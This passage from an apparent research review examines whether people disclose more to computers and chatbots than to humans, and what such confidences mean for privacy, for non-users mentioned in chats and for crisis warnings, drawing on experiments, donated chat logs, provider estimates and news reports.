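The effect may also change with familiarity. Gratch and colleagues cite a dissertation by Vardoulakis in which patients repeatedly used a health-tracking system. Those who interacted with a virtual human gave increasingly flattering accounts of themselves, while those who used a text-based system gave less flattering ones.

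These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that service members told a virtual human more than they told a form. The form had no face, so people should have disclosed more to it. Both results could be right, but the experiments on faces deserve more weight because they compared separate groups of people and did not always put the same format first.

### Impartial and discreet

People may also tell machines more because of a mental shortcut that Sundar and Kim call the machine heuristic. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short review of research on conversational programs, describes it as the belief that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. According to Cox, Sundar and Kim found that the more strongly people held this belief, the more likely they were to give personal information to such a program. But people who trust machines may also differ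 from others in ways that could explain the result.

The shortcut combines two assumptions: that a machine is impartial and doesn't think less of anyone, and that it is discreet and doesn't pass things on. Someone could easily believe one and not the other.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked about judgement and confidentiality separately. Across three studies, 1,951 participants recalled a recent emotional experience and rated what it would be like to share it with an AI chatbot or with a human stranger. They expected much less judgement from the AI (d = 0.71) but only slightly more confidentiality (d = 0.17).

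The average for confidentiality is small because participants disagreed. Those who preferred to talk to the AI thought it would keep a confidence better than a person would (d = 0.51), while those who preferred a human thought the opposite, by nearly as much (d = 0.47). People therefore don't seem to share a general assumption that machines are discreet. Beliefs about emotional support predicted people's choices best, and beliefs about judgement predicted them better than beliefs about confidentiality did. However, Shi and colleagues measured whom people chose to talk to, not how much they then revealed.

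People may overestimate how much others will judge them. After a five-minute conversation with a stranger, participants rated human listeners as far less judgmental than they had beforehand (d = 1.02). The listeners had been told to be supportive, so the result may not hold for strangers in general, and is even less likely to hold for employers or relatives.

People who know more about computers don't seem to disclose less to them, which is evidence against an older theory that people trust computers because they don't understand them. Weisband and Kiesler cite a study in which computer scientists disclosed even more on a computer than other people did. In their own pooled data, the effect of using a computer on disclosure was no smaller for students, who presumably knew more about computers, than for other adults.

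When researchers ask people directly, their answers vary. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they would rather disclose some topics to a chatbot than to a human. Of those who answered, 14 found the chatbot easier, 6 preferred a human, and 44 saw no great difference. One of the 14 called the chatbot "less judgmental and more private", while some of the 6 worried that what they said would become part of the chatbot's data. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people interviewed by an AI said they felt more at ease, or opened up more readily, because nobody seemed to be watching or assessing them. People are not always right about why they did something, so these remarks are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

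An experiment could separate the effect of not being judged from the effect of not being watched by a person. Researchers could tell all participants that no person will ever see their answers, and tell half of them that the program will rate their character. If that half disclosed less than the rest, it would show that a machine's judgement matters to people even when no person sees the answers.

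### Returning a confidence

When one person confides something, the other tends to confide something in return. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that this reciprocity also affects whether people reveal intimate information to a computer, as does the sequence of the exchange.

Later results are mixed on whether people reveal more to a machine that discloses things about itself. Kang and Morie had some interviewers confess before each question, for example admitting to telling lies before asking whether the participant ever lied. This made no overall difference to how far people slanted their answers. An earlier experiment by Kang and Gratch, however, had found that people revealed more to characters that talked about themselves. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites one chatbot whose disclosures led users to share deeper thoughts over time, and another whose deep disclosures created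 no intimacy.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 492 German students took turns answering personal questions with a partner whose replies either a language model or a real person had written in advance. When the students believed that the partner was human, they disclosed slightly more to the language model than to the real people. The model's replies were also more revealing, and students tended to disclose more when their partner had. This link was weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation between students. The measure was also crude, because software counted words about the self, emotions and other people, and someone can use many such words without revealing anything they would mind a stranger knowing.

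Reciprocity can explain why people tell one machine more than another. It doesn't explain well why they tell machines more than they tell other people, since people can also share something personal in return, and what they share, unlike a machine's disclosures, is true.

Kleinert and colleagues also varied whether students were told that their partner was a person or an AI. Students who believed it was an AI wrote shorter replies and felt less close to it. This seems to contradict what Gratch and colleagues found, but the situations differed. The students were getting to know someone, so they had less reason to make an effort for a program. People in a health interview have something to hide, and more reason to hide it if they think a person is listening. Believing that the listener is a machine may therefore help people talk about shameful subjects but have little effect, or even a harmful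 one, in a friendly chat.

### Which causes have support

The best-supported explanation is that people believe nobody is watching. The experiment that tested this directly is weaker than its published effect size suggests, but the sealed-envelope evidence comes from a very different method and supports the same conclusion. The next best-supported explanation is that a moving face inhibits disclosure, on which two experiments agree. The explanation people mention most often is that machines don't judge. It is plausible, but the evidence so far links this assumption more to whom people choose to talk to than to what they reveal.

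The other explanations are closer to conjecture. The effect of having someone in the room is hard to separate from the effect of being seen. Rapport may well help, but the service-member studies can't show that it does. People also disagree about whether machines are discreet at all.

Even the best-supported cause concerns whether someone is watching at the time, not whether someone will see the answers later. The people who sealed their answers in envelopes knew that someone would open them, and the service members knew that a research team would have a video of their interviews. The comparison between the official military form and the anonymous one came closest to testing the effect of a later reader. In it, 24 people reported six symptoms on the official form and eight on the anonymous one. Lucas and colleagues cite a much larger study in which service members who answered anonymously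 reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms, but those people had volunteered to answer again and may have been the ones with more to report.

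## Whether the effect holds for today's chatbots

When a boy answered a computer's questions about drugs in 1995, the program stored his answers without replying. Someone who tells a chatbot about a cocaine habit today gets several paragraphs back, usually sympathetic ones. Some chatbots also carry details over from one conversation to the next, so the subject may come up again weeks later. The user also knows that a company runs the chatbot.

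We can't tell from the older experiments what these changes do. A sympathetic reply might draw people out, or it might make the program seem more like a person who could think badly of them. Memory spares people from telling a painful story twice, but they also can't count on the program to forget it. The company behind the chatbot probably matters too, since people's greater openness on computers than on paper seemed to depend on anonymity.

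A chatbot's replies also change with what the user has already confided. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, had a language model play invented characters who chatted with four other models. They varied how much the characters had revealed earlier but kept their latest messages equally personal. The replies differed with that history, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the character's perspective. Most of the differences remained several turns after the character returned to small talk. So an experiment in which each participant chats for ten minutes may not reveal much about a conversation that has been running for hours.

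The human in the comparison has also changed. The older studies compared a computer with a survey interviewer or a doctor taking a history. Today's users compare a chatbot with their therapist, friends or father, and they have different reasons for keeping things from each.

### People who already confide in chatbots

Interviews provide the clearest accounts of greater openness. Of the 20 people with mental health conditions whom Purohit and Heuer interviewed, 11 described using a chatbot as an outlet where they expected no judgement. One man said that raising sexual anxiety with a counsellor would be "really, really embarrassing" and that raising it even with a doctor was difficult, but he found it easier with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot.

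Some users confided in a chatbot more to spare other people than to protect themselves. A man whose father was being treated for cancer talked to ChatGPT every day about his own worry, because he didn't want to add to his father's. A woman with post-traumatic stress disorder had friends but did not want to lean on them. This motive may be important for chatbots, but the older experiments could not have picked it up, because nobody answering a drug survey worries about burdening the interviewer.

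Vecchione and colleagues heard similar things from their 18 American users. One told them, "I can't help but feel judgment when I'm talking to a real person", while accepting that the person wasn't judging. Others had nobody to talk to. One participant could not afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. Another relied on a chatbot to talk through feelings and wished there were somebody to tell instead. Without a chatbot, people like this might tell nobody. They disclose more with one, but that doesn't mean they find a machine easier to talk to than a person.

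Both studies recruited people who were already using chatbots for support. Anyone who had tried to confide in a chatbot, felt foolish and stopped would not have qualified. The interviews therefore show that some people tell chatbots what they keep from others, but not how common this is.

Some of the same preference appears among people who didn't seek out a chatbot but were interviewed by one. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025), an AI interviewer called 104 members of an American survey panel and said at the start that it was an AI. Of the 70 who picked up, 29 hung up during the introduction and 30 finished the survey, which included questions about personal finances, crime and violence. A human interviewer then called back those who had answered at least one question, and reached 24. Most said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a person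 on such topics, and six were more comfortable with it. Six weeks earlier, after a test of a version that stuttered and sometimes fell silent, nobody had said they were more comfortable with the AI.

These answers could be wrong in either direction. A person asked the questions, so some respondents may have been too polite to say they preferred the machine. But the 29 who hung up never got the follow-up call, and some of them probably hung up because they were talking to a machine. Three of the researchers worked for the company that built the interviewer. Leybzon and colleagues measured only comfort, not whether people admitted more.

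The economist Xavier Jaravel told Fast Company Middle East that after AI-led interviews with French voters and others, about half of the participants said they would rather be interviewed again by an AI, 15% preferred a human, and 35% didn't mind. Jaravel attributed this to the AI being non-judgmental. However, the participants had just been interviewed by an AI and had to imagine the human interview they were comparing it with.

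Two other papers support this in less detail. *MimiTalk* (2025) compared AI and human interviews and reports that people shared candid views on sensitive topics with the AI, though the human interviews captured emotional and cultural nuance better. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them for subjects such as money and sexuality, where people may try to look good in front of a human interviewer.

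### Experiments that found no difference

*Digital Confessions* (Croes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. In it, 286 people interacted with a partner that was either a human or a chatbot, and either low or high in empathy. Participants then rated how intimate their own disclosures had been. The ratings did not differ between people who had a human partner and people who had a chatbot.

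Participants feared judgement less with the chatbot, as the older theory predicts, but they trusted the human more. Neither fear of judgement nor trust had a direct effect on how intimate people said they had been; only perceived anonymity did. The analysis therefore doesn't really support the explanation that the two differences cancelled out.

The experiment found no difference, at least in people's own ratings, but it could have missed a small one. If the participants split evenly, about 143 talked to each kind of partner. With groups of that size, the experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.62, the gap between computers and face-to-face interviewers in the older pooled studies. It would have missed a true effect of 0.2 about six times in ten.

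Kleinert and colleagues also found no difference in disclosure between students who thought their partner was a person and those who thought it was an AI, but the second group wrote less and felt less close to their partner. The table gives the figures for the 334 students in this comparison, who each answered eight personal questions.

| Average | Told it was a person | Told it was an AI |
|---|---|---|
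| Closeness to the partner afterwards (scale of 1 to 9) | 4.17 | 3.72 |
| Words written | 198 | 182 |
| Words about the self, emotions or other people, per 100 written | 34.1 | 34.1 |

The gaps in closeness and length are both small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and unlikely to be due to chance. The last row gives disclosure as a proportion of the words written. Multiplying it by length gives roughly 68 words of disclosure to a "person" and 62 to an "AI", so whether the label reduced disclosure depends on whether one counts the words or their share of the total.

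The design also limited how much the study could show about disclosing things people usually hide. Kleinert and colleagues excluded anyone who had mental health difficulties, was in psychiatric treatment, or misused alcohol or drugs. This is reasonable in a study of making friends, but it removes many of the people who would have had something to hide. The partner's answers were fixed in advance, so the partner could not respond to anything a student confided.

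*Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites controlled comparisons in which people chose much the same topics with a human, a robot and a voice-only program. Kwok and colleagues cite an experiment by Ho and colleagues in which confiding in a chatbot had emotional effects comparable to those of confiding in a person. The similar benefits suggest that people were sincere with the chatbot, but they don't imply that people disclosed similar amounts to both.

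### Experiments in which people told a person more

*Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020) reports three laboratory experiments at the University of Glasgow with 26, 27 and 61 people. Each participant talked to a man, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker in random order, answering scripted questions from each. The questions were about student life in the first experiment and about topics such as work, family, relationships and health in the others. The same man controlled both machines from outside the room, although participants believed the machines ran by themselves.

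| Average words per answer | Human | Robot | Smart speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (26 people) | 132 | 97 | 90 |
| Experiment 2 (27 people) | 89 | 46 | 47 |
| Experiment 3 (61 people) | 127 | 86 | 85 |

Participants disclosed more to the human than to each machine in all three experiments, but the differences were significant only in the second and third. Participants mostly knew they were telling the human more. They rated their disclosure to him highest in all three experiments, though in the second the difference between him and the robot could have been due to chance.

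Part of the gap probably arises because people speak more slowly to machines. In the third experiment, participants said 48% more words to the man than to the robot but spoke to him for only 24% longer. They spoke to him at about 155 words a minute and to both machines at about 130, as one might to a listener with poor hearing. The man also had the advantage of familiarity. In two of the experiments he ran every session alone, so participants had met him before he asked them anything, whereas most had never spoken to a robot.

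A longer answer doesn't necessarily reveal more. An answer about hobbies can run to 200 words without containing anything private, while "I was arrested in March" takes five. The older survey experiments counted admissions of drug use or crime, whereas Laban and colleagues counted every word, whether or not it revealed anything private.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers used text chat instead of a talking robot. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) had 22 adults chat with two identical chatbots that followed the same script. They introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that participants wrote longer answers to Sam and found Sam more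 comforting.

Most participants suspected that Sam, like the openly artificial D12, was a chatbot, so it is hard to treat the result as evidence about people and machines. They may have written more to Sam because they were playing along, or because a longer answer seemed polite to somebody with a name. Their answers to D12 were shorter but more emotional, so a comparison based on emotion instead of length would have favored D12. The study had only 22 participants and used neutral topics, so neither finding is strong evidence.

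The remaining evidence comes from people imagining a medical consultation. In *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024) gave 1,183 adults in Germany, Austria and Switzerland 12 short scenarios each, in which they had an unexplained illness and consulted a doctor, a doctor who used an AI system, or a chatbot alone. Participants said they would disclose most to the doctor and least to the chatbot, and the difference was large. They also expected the chatbot to invade their privacy most.

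The chatbot did not do relatively well in the psychiatric scenarios, although it should have if embarrassment drives people toward machines. People were less willing to disclose in psychiatry whoever they were consulting, and they were still most willing to disclose to the doctor. But Riedl and colleagues collected their data in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, so most participants were probably picturing something like the customer-service bots of the time.

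### The 2026 medical chatbot experiment

*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment of this kind. Its abstract reports that people were "significantly less willing to disclose sensitive health information to chatbots than to humans", but the full results are more complicated.

The researchers randomly assigned 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation with a doctor in person, a doctor over text chat, or a chatbot called MindGuideBot. All of them read the same conversation, which ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" They then rated how willing they would be to disclose private information and how uninhibited they felt.

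| Average rating | Doctor in person | Doctor over text chat | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to disclose | 4.78 | 4.23 | 3.85 |
| Feeling uninhibited | 4.76 | 4.52 | 4.44 |
| "I think I had a chat with a machine-based agent" (out of 7) | 3.10 | 5.12 | 5.92 |

People were less willing to disclose information to the chatbot than to the doctor in person (d = 0.59). They were also less willing to disclose it to the doctor over text chat than in person. Comparing the chatbot with the doctor over text chat isolates the effect of the machine, and that difference was not significant (d = 0.22, p = 0.15). More than half of the chatbot's disadvantage was therefore already present when people used text chat with a doctor.

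The last row of the table casts doubt even on that comparison. People who were supposed to be texting a doctor mostly agreed that they had been chatting with a machine. If they believed it, both groups thought they were talking to a chatbot, and their similar answers are unsurprising.

The experiment gives no sign that a chatbot made people feel freer. Ratings of inhibition barely differed, and the small differences favoured the doctor in person. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that lack of trust in medical AI outweighed any such freedom. This may be right, but they did not measure trust. Their participants also only predicted how they would respond to a question, without actually being asked it.

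### Why the results conflict

| Study | People | What researchers measured | Which listener came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Digital Confessions* | 286 | Own rating of intimacy after an interaction | Neither |
| Kleinert and colleagues | 334 | Type and number of words written | Neither by type; "human" by number |
| Laban and colleagues | 26, 27 and 61 | Words spoken; own rating | Human |
| Warren-Smith and colleagues | 22 | Words written; own rating | "Human" |
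| Riedl and colleagues | 1,183 | Intention in an imagined visit | Human |
| Alsaad and colleagues | 373 | Willingness in an imagined visit | Human in person; no clear difference over text |
| Leybzon and colleagues | 24 | Comfort after a real call | Mostly equal; some preferred the AI |

One explanation is that people don't do what they say they will. In the two imagined medical visits, people reported only what they intended to disclose. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, recorded what 222 people told chatbots that varied in how humanlike they were. They concluded that actual disclosure works differently from the intention to disclose. Trusting a chatbot did not necessarily lead people to disclose more to it. Worrying about privacy led them to disclose less, though this effect was weaker when the information was highly sensitive. That is surprising,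 since sensitive information could hurt them most, but perhaps people with a serious problem need to talk about it more than they need to keep it private.

Surveys of intention could therefore underestimate what people confide when they are actually in trouble. Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, asked 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine consulting a chatbot about a condition such as anaemia or an eating disorder. Average willingness to share personal information was 2.61 out of 5, and it was about the same for sensitive conditions as for others. The study had no human listener for comparison, so this result doesn't rule out the idea that embarrassment makes people prefer confiding in machines. People might be less willing to tell a person about an eating disorder than about anaemia, but equally willing to tell a chatbot about either. Their willingness to tell a chatbot would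 then rise relative to their willingness to tell a person as the subject became more sensitive.

The gap between intention and behaviour can't be the whole explanation, because Laban and colleagues recorded real speech and people still said more to the man than to the machine.

What people stood to lose or gain probably matters more. The participants in Glasgow were discussing their jobs and spare time and had little reason to hide anything, so nothing offset the human's advantages as a listener. In the older pooled experiments, the computer's lead was also much smaller on ordinary questions than on sensitive ones. Patients, by contrast, have a reason to tell a doctor their symptoms, because a doctor can prescribe, refer and take responsibility, and hiding symptoms defeats the purpose of the visit. Hearing voices is embarrassing to admit, but a person would also want a doctor to know about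 it. The man with sexual anxiety wanted honest answers about something he found very hard to mention.

The people Purohit and Heuer interviewed used chatbots for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but thought them inadequate for trauma, suicidal thoughts and complicated social situations. If that is typical, people are more willing to take embarrassing problems to a chatbot than emergencies. But the interviewees were reflecting calmly, and someone awake at three in the morning may not keep to the same limits.

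The result could also change as people get used to chatbots. Most of the experiments captured a first meeting, when a human listener has an advantage because everybody has practice talking to people. Vecchione and colleagues found that most of their participants had started with work or school tasks and drifted into personal subjects, often without noticing. Kwok and colleagues cite research by Skjuve and colleagues in which disclosure to chatbots became more personal over repeated sessions. In the Dutch survey, people who had used chatbots before were more willing to confide in one, although that willingness could be why they had tried chatbots.

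Disclosure doesn't always deepen, however. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025), 26 students did daily therapy exercises at home for two weeks with either a robot or a chatbot, both running on a language model. Students' disclosures became more intimate over time with the robot and less intimate with the chatbot. These students were doing set exercises for a study, whereas Vecchione's participants chose to keep returning, and anyone who got bored could leave.

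The results may conflict mainly because some studies assign people a listener and others look at people who chose one. Suppose that a third of people would tell a chatbot more, a third would tell a person more, and the rest would tell both the same. An experiment that assigns listeners at random would show an average difference near zero. Interviews with people who use chatbots for support would mostly reach the first third, and would show them opening up a great deal. Both results would be correct. Shi and colleagues found a similar split among the people they studied over whether an AI keeps confidences.

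The records that chatbot companies hold come from people who choose to confide in chatbots, so an average that includes people who would never tell a chatbot anything is a poor guide to what those records contain. Experiments may also leave out the company that keeps the records. Laban and colleagues gave participants assurances that users of commercial chatbots don't get. They said that the smart speaker had no connection to Google and that its Wi-Fi was off, and they promised to anonymise the recordings.

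At a minimum, this evidence suggests that some people who choose to use chatbots for support tell them things they have kept from a therapist, a doctor or their friends. The reasons they give are fear of judgement, embarrassment and not wanting to be a burden. None of these experiments shows that people in general reveal more sensitive information to a modern chatbot than to a person who asks the same thing in the same setting. For everyday subjects and imagined medical visits, the results mostly point to more disclosure to the person.

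## What people confide to chatbots and where the risks concentrate

Companies that store chatbot conversations rarely let outsiders read them. Researchers can instead study chats donated by users, simulated chats, or what providers publish, but each method misses different people.

### Chats that users donated

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, studied users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters such as romantic partners, fictional heroes and therapists. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They paid 1,131 American adults $4 each to complete a survey, and paid 237 of them another $20 each to share chat histories, which came to 4,664 sessions of about 100 messages each.

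A language model sorted the messages by how much they disclosed, rating those that were personal, sensitive or emotionally vulnerable as high in self-disclosure. Among the conversations high in self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. Some users described a constant fear of death that they couldn't explain. One recalled foster parents who had used the word "bad", and anxiously asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent".

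The 18.0% figure for mentions of suicide is a share of the conversations that the software had picked out as highly personal, not of all Character.AI users or all their chats.

The sample excludes people under 18 and anyone who had used the platform for less than a month or tried fewer than three characters. Donors had to install a browser extension and download files, which favours people comfortable with computers. They also chose which conversations to share and may have held back the most painful ones, so the true figures could be higher.

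Role play could push the figures the other way. Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate role play in 68.0% of the donated sessions and "risky and dark" role play in 30.7%. If a user writes a scene in which a character wants to die, neither software nor a human reader can always tell whether the user feels the same. Three human annotators agreed with the software's disclosure labels 92% of the time, but they too had only the text.

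The donated chats also show that people don't reliably report what is in their own logs. Only 11.8% of those surveyed said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, yet users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the donated sessions.

### OpenAI's own estimates

A provider can study all of its users' chats instead of relying on donated ones. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Another 2025 estimate put the share of messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent at 0.05%. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the percentages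 can't be added together.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% to the 900 million users that OpenAI cites, which gives 1.35 million people a week. The yearly total must be higher, unless the same people show these signs every week.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement could change these numbers a great deal, because such conversations are so rare. If its software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who had shown no sign of suicidal planning, those false alarms would come to 0.10% of users, two-thirds of the published figure, unless OpenAI corrected for them. The estimate could also be too low, since it counts only explicit indicators and many people hint. It can't include people who use a different chatbot or who never type their suicidal thoughts.

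The Character.AI figure for suicidal thoughts is 120 times OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning, but the two don't conflict because they have different denominators. OpenAI's figure is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT that week, including people who only wanted a recipe or some code. The Character.AI figure, from Zhang and colleagues, is a share of the most personal conversations among people who agreed to donate their chats with fictional companions.

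### What a reader can work out

A log also reveals things that the user never meant to tell. To measure how much, researchers need to know the truth about each user, which real logs don't provide. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated the users. They took 240 profiles from a large American health survey, 80 each from people with low, moderate and serious psychological distress. One language model played the person and was told to chat casually, treat personal information as private and stay vague about anything too sensitive. Another played the chatbot and couldn't see the profile.

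A model then read each finished conversation and tried to infer 21 facts about the user, such as age, occupation, marital status and psychiatric diagnoses, with up to three guesses for each. Its first guesses recovered 33% of the average profile, or about 7 facts. Counting all three guesses raised this to 41%. The conversations were short, averaging 12 user messages.

The lower figure is more informative because three guesses are too generous for many of these facts. The survey's distress score has only three levels, and whether someone is in counselling has only two answers, so three guesses are enough to cover every possible answer. Wang and colleagues also allowed three guesses for the study's most alarming result, that 45% of conversations exposed all six of the most sensitive facts, so that result has the same problem.

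The simulated chats were checked against transcripts of real counselling sessions, and both revealed about nine of the 21 facts on average, but not the same ones.

| Fact | Simulated chats that revealed it | Real counselling sessions that revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 98% | 58% |
| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Educational level | 28% | 60% |
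| Sex | 25% | 86% |

The simulated users revealed more about their diagnoses than real counselling clients did, and less about who they were. If real chatbot users resemble those clients, their logs contain fewer diagnoses than the study suggests, but more of the ordinary details that would help a reader identify them. It is hard to be sure, because the clients were talking to a counsellor and the transcripts were publicly available.

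The model used the most revealing conversation to reconstruct a profile of a 43-year-old married mother with a master's degree who worked as a health practitioner in a hospital and had an anxiety disorder and depression. A colleague on her ward could probably identify her from that description, although a stranger couldn't.

The risks from these logs fall unevenly. A few companies hold most of the logs, and the users who confide most may be those with the most distress and the fewest friends. The logs also describe people who never used the chatbot and may contain warnings that a friend or doctor would once have heard.

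### A few companies hold many people's secrets

A single breach of a large chatbot provider's records could expose the confidences of millions of people, compared with perhaps fifty clients in a break-in at a therapist's office. A company can also expose all its users at once without a breach, for example by changing its rules on data retention or advertising.

A chatbot user's words could well be less likely to leak than a therapy client's, because a large technology company can afford a security team, while a therapist may rely on a lock and an old laptop. But a single failure at the company would expose far more people.

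Chatbot histories also mix kinds of information that people used to keep in different places. Most of the users whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had drifted from work tasks into personal subjects. Someone who does this may leave a CV, a letter to a landlord and an account of a breakdown in the same history. The CV identifies the person, and the account of the breakdown could harm them.

### Distressed and isolated users

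Isolated people seem to confide more in chatbots, though the link is weak. Zhang and colleagues asked the 1,131 Character.AI users how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters, and how freely they disclosed things to chatbots. People with fewer confidants disclosed more, and the result was very unlikely to be due to chance. But number of confidants, age, gender and relationship status together explained only about 3% of the differences in disclosure. In the donated chats, people with fewer confidants did not have a higher share of companionship conversations.

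The interviews by Vecchione and colleagues illustrate how isolation leads to disclosure. One participant worked remotely, had little contact with the outside world and sometimes used Claude as a "pseudo friend". Others had moved for work or study and lost their therapist, friends and family support all at once, but a chatbot was available the same evening.

The evidence that distressed people disclose more is mixed. Among the 11.8% of survey respondents who used chatbots mainly for companionship, those who disclosed more reported lower well-being (a coefficient of about −0.30). Among everyone else, the coefficient was slightly positive (0.08). When Zhang and colleagues instead identified companionship from users' descriptions of their chatbots, the difference between the groups could easily have been chance. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether unhappy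 people confide more or confiding makes people unhappier.

Wang and colleagues found no link between users' distress and how much of their profile a model could recover. Counting all three guesses, the model recovered 39.8% of the profile for people with low distress, 41.1% for moderate and 40.7% for serious. This is weak evidence, because a language model wrote the users' messages, under instructions to portray every user as going through a difficult period. A simulation like this can't show whether real people disclose more as their distress worsens.

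Counting exposed facts also gives a job title the same weight as a psychiatric diagnosis. Wang and colleagues point out that even if distressed users reveal no more facts than others, the facts they reveal can do them more damage. That claim seems safer than saying that the most distressed users disclose the most.

### People who never agreed

The man who talked to ChatGPT every day about his father's cancer had chosen to use it and could delete the chats, but his father had not chosen this and might not know that a company in California held a record of his illness.

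People can rarely confide anything serious without mentioning someone else, such as a spouse in a complaint about a marriage or an abuser in a memory of abuse. The Character.AI donors consented to a study of their chats, but the foster parents mentioned in one chat did not.

Nobody seems to have measured how many non-users the logs describe. The 21 facts in the simulated chats all describe the user, and OpenAI's estimates count users and messages. If each person who confides in a chatbot mentions even two others who don't use it, the logs describe more non-users than users.

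The usual protections do little for people whom users mention in their chats. Only the account holder can delete a chat or opt out of training. Names in the text can survive de-identification, and if the account holder's name is still attached, "my husband" is enough to identify him. The record is also one-sided. A person describing a former partner after a bad evening may be unfair or wrong, and the partner has no chance to reply.

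People have always discussed their families with therapists and friends, and expecting them to ask permission first would be unreasonable, but friends forget most of what they hear.

### Warnings that reach only a log

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but NPR reports that they didn't know she was suicidal, and neither did her best friend or her therapist. Months later, the friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Rottenberg had used it as a therapist called Harry and had told it that she was suicidal.

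Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Nobody can check this, since Rottenberg might have hidden her distress just as completely without a chatbot. But the case does show that a person can describe a crisis at length to a machine while everyone around them sees only ordinary worry.

*Disclosure is not destigmatization* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains why this could happen more widely. Chen and colleagues argue that many researchers are wrong to take people's openness with AI as a sign that it reduces the stigma of mental illness. People keep quiet about an illness partly because they expect others to judge or reject them. A chatbot gives them somewhere to talk without that risk, but it doesn't change what they expect from their family, employer or doctor. They can therefore become more open with the machine while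 staying just as guarded with everyone else. Chen and colleagues call this "stigma buffering".

Chen and colleagues add that most of the relevant studies measured people's willingness to disclose, not whether they felt less stigma afterwards. For instance, when service members reported more symptoms to a virtual human than on an official form, nobody asked whether they had become more willing to tell their commanders or families. Chen and colleagues accept that some programs reduce stigma, but these are designed to do so, for example by introducing users to a character with a mental illness, and they work quite differently from a private conversation about one's own troubles.

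The paper makes an argument and contains no new data. It establishes that disclosure to AI need not reduce concealment from people, but does not show that it increases concealment. Some users may confide in the chatbot instead of a friend, who then misses a warning. Others would have told nobody, so the chat log holds a warning that would not otherwise exist. Still others may use the chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation and then have it. To find out how common each outcome is, researchers would have to follow people over time and ask their friends and doctors what they had heard.

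A warning in a log is useful only if it leads to help. ChatGPT suggested that Rottenberg contact 988, the American crisis line, but it is unclear whether she did. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die by suicide need to connect with a human trained to assess the risk.

OpenAI has since created some ways to alert another person when a user's chats raise concern. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend, relative or carer whom the company may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. Because users must set it up themselves, the feature will probably miss many people who hide their distress from everyone.

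OpenAI offers alerts to parents who link their account to their teenager's. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that its testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters, OpenAI disputed the tests, saying that alerts can take several hours to activate after accounts are linked and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the tests, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced alerts. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts during a crisis might receive no alerts for the first few hours.

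### When candour exposes misuse

People who are doing something wrong also treat chatbots as a private place to write. In a February 2026 threat report, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert online campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit a progress report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

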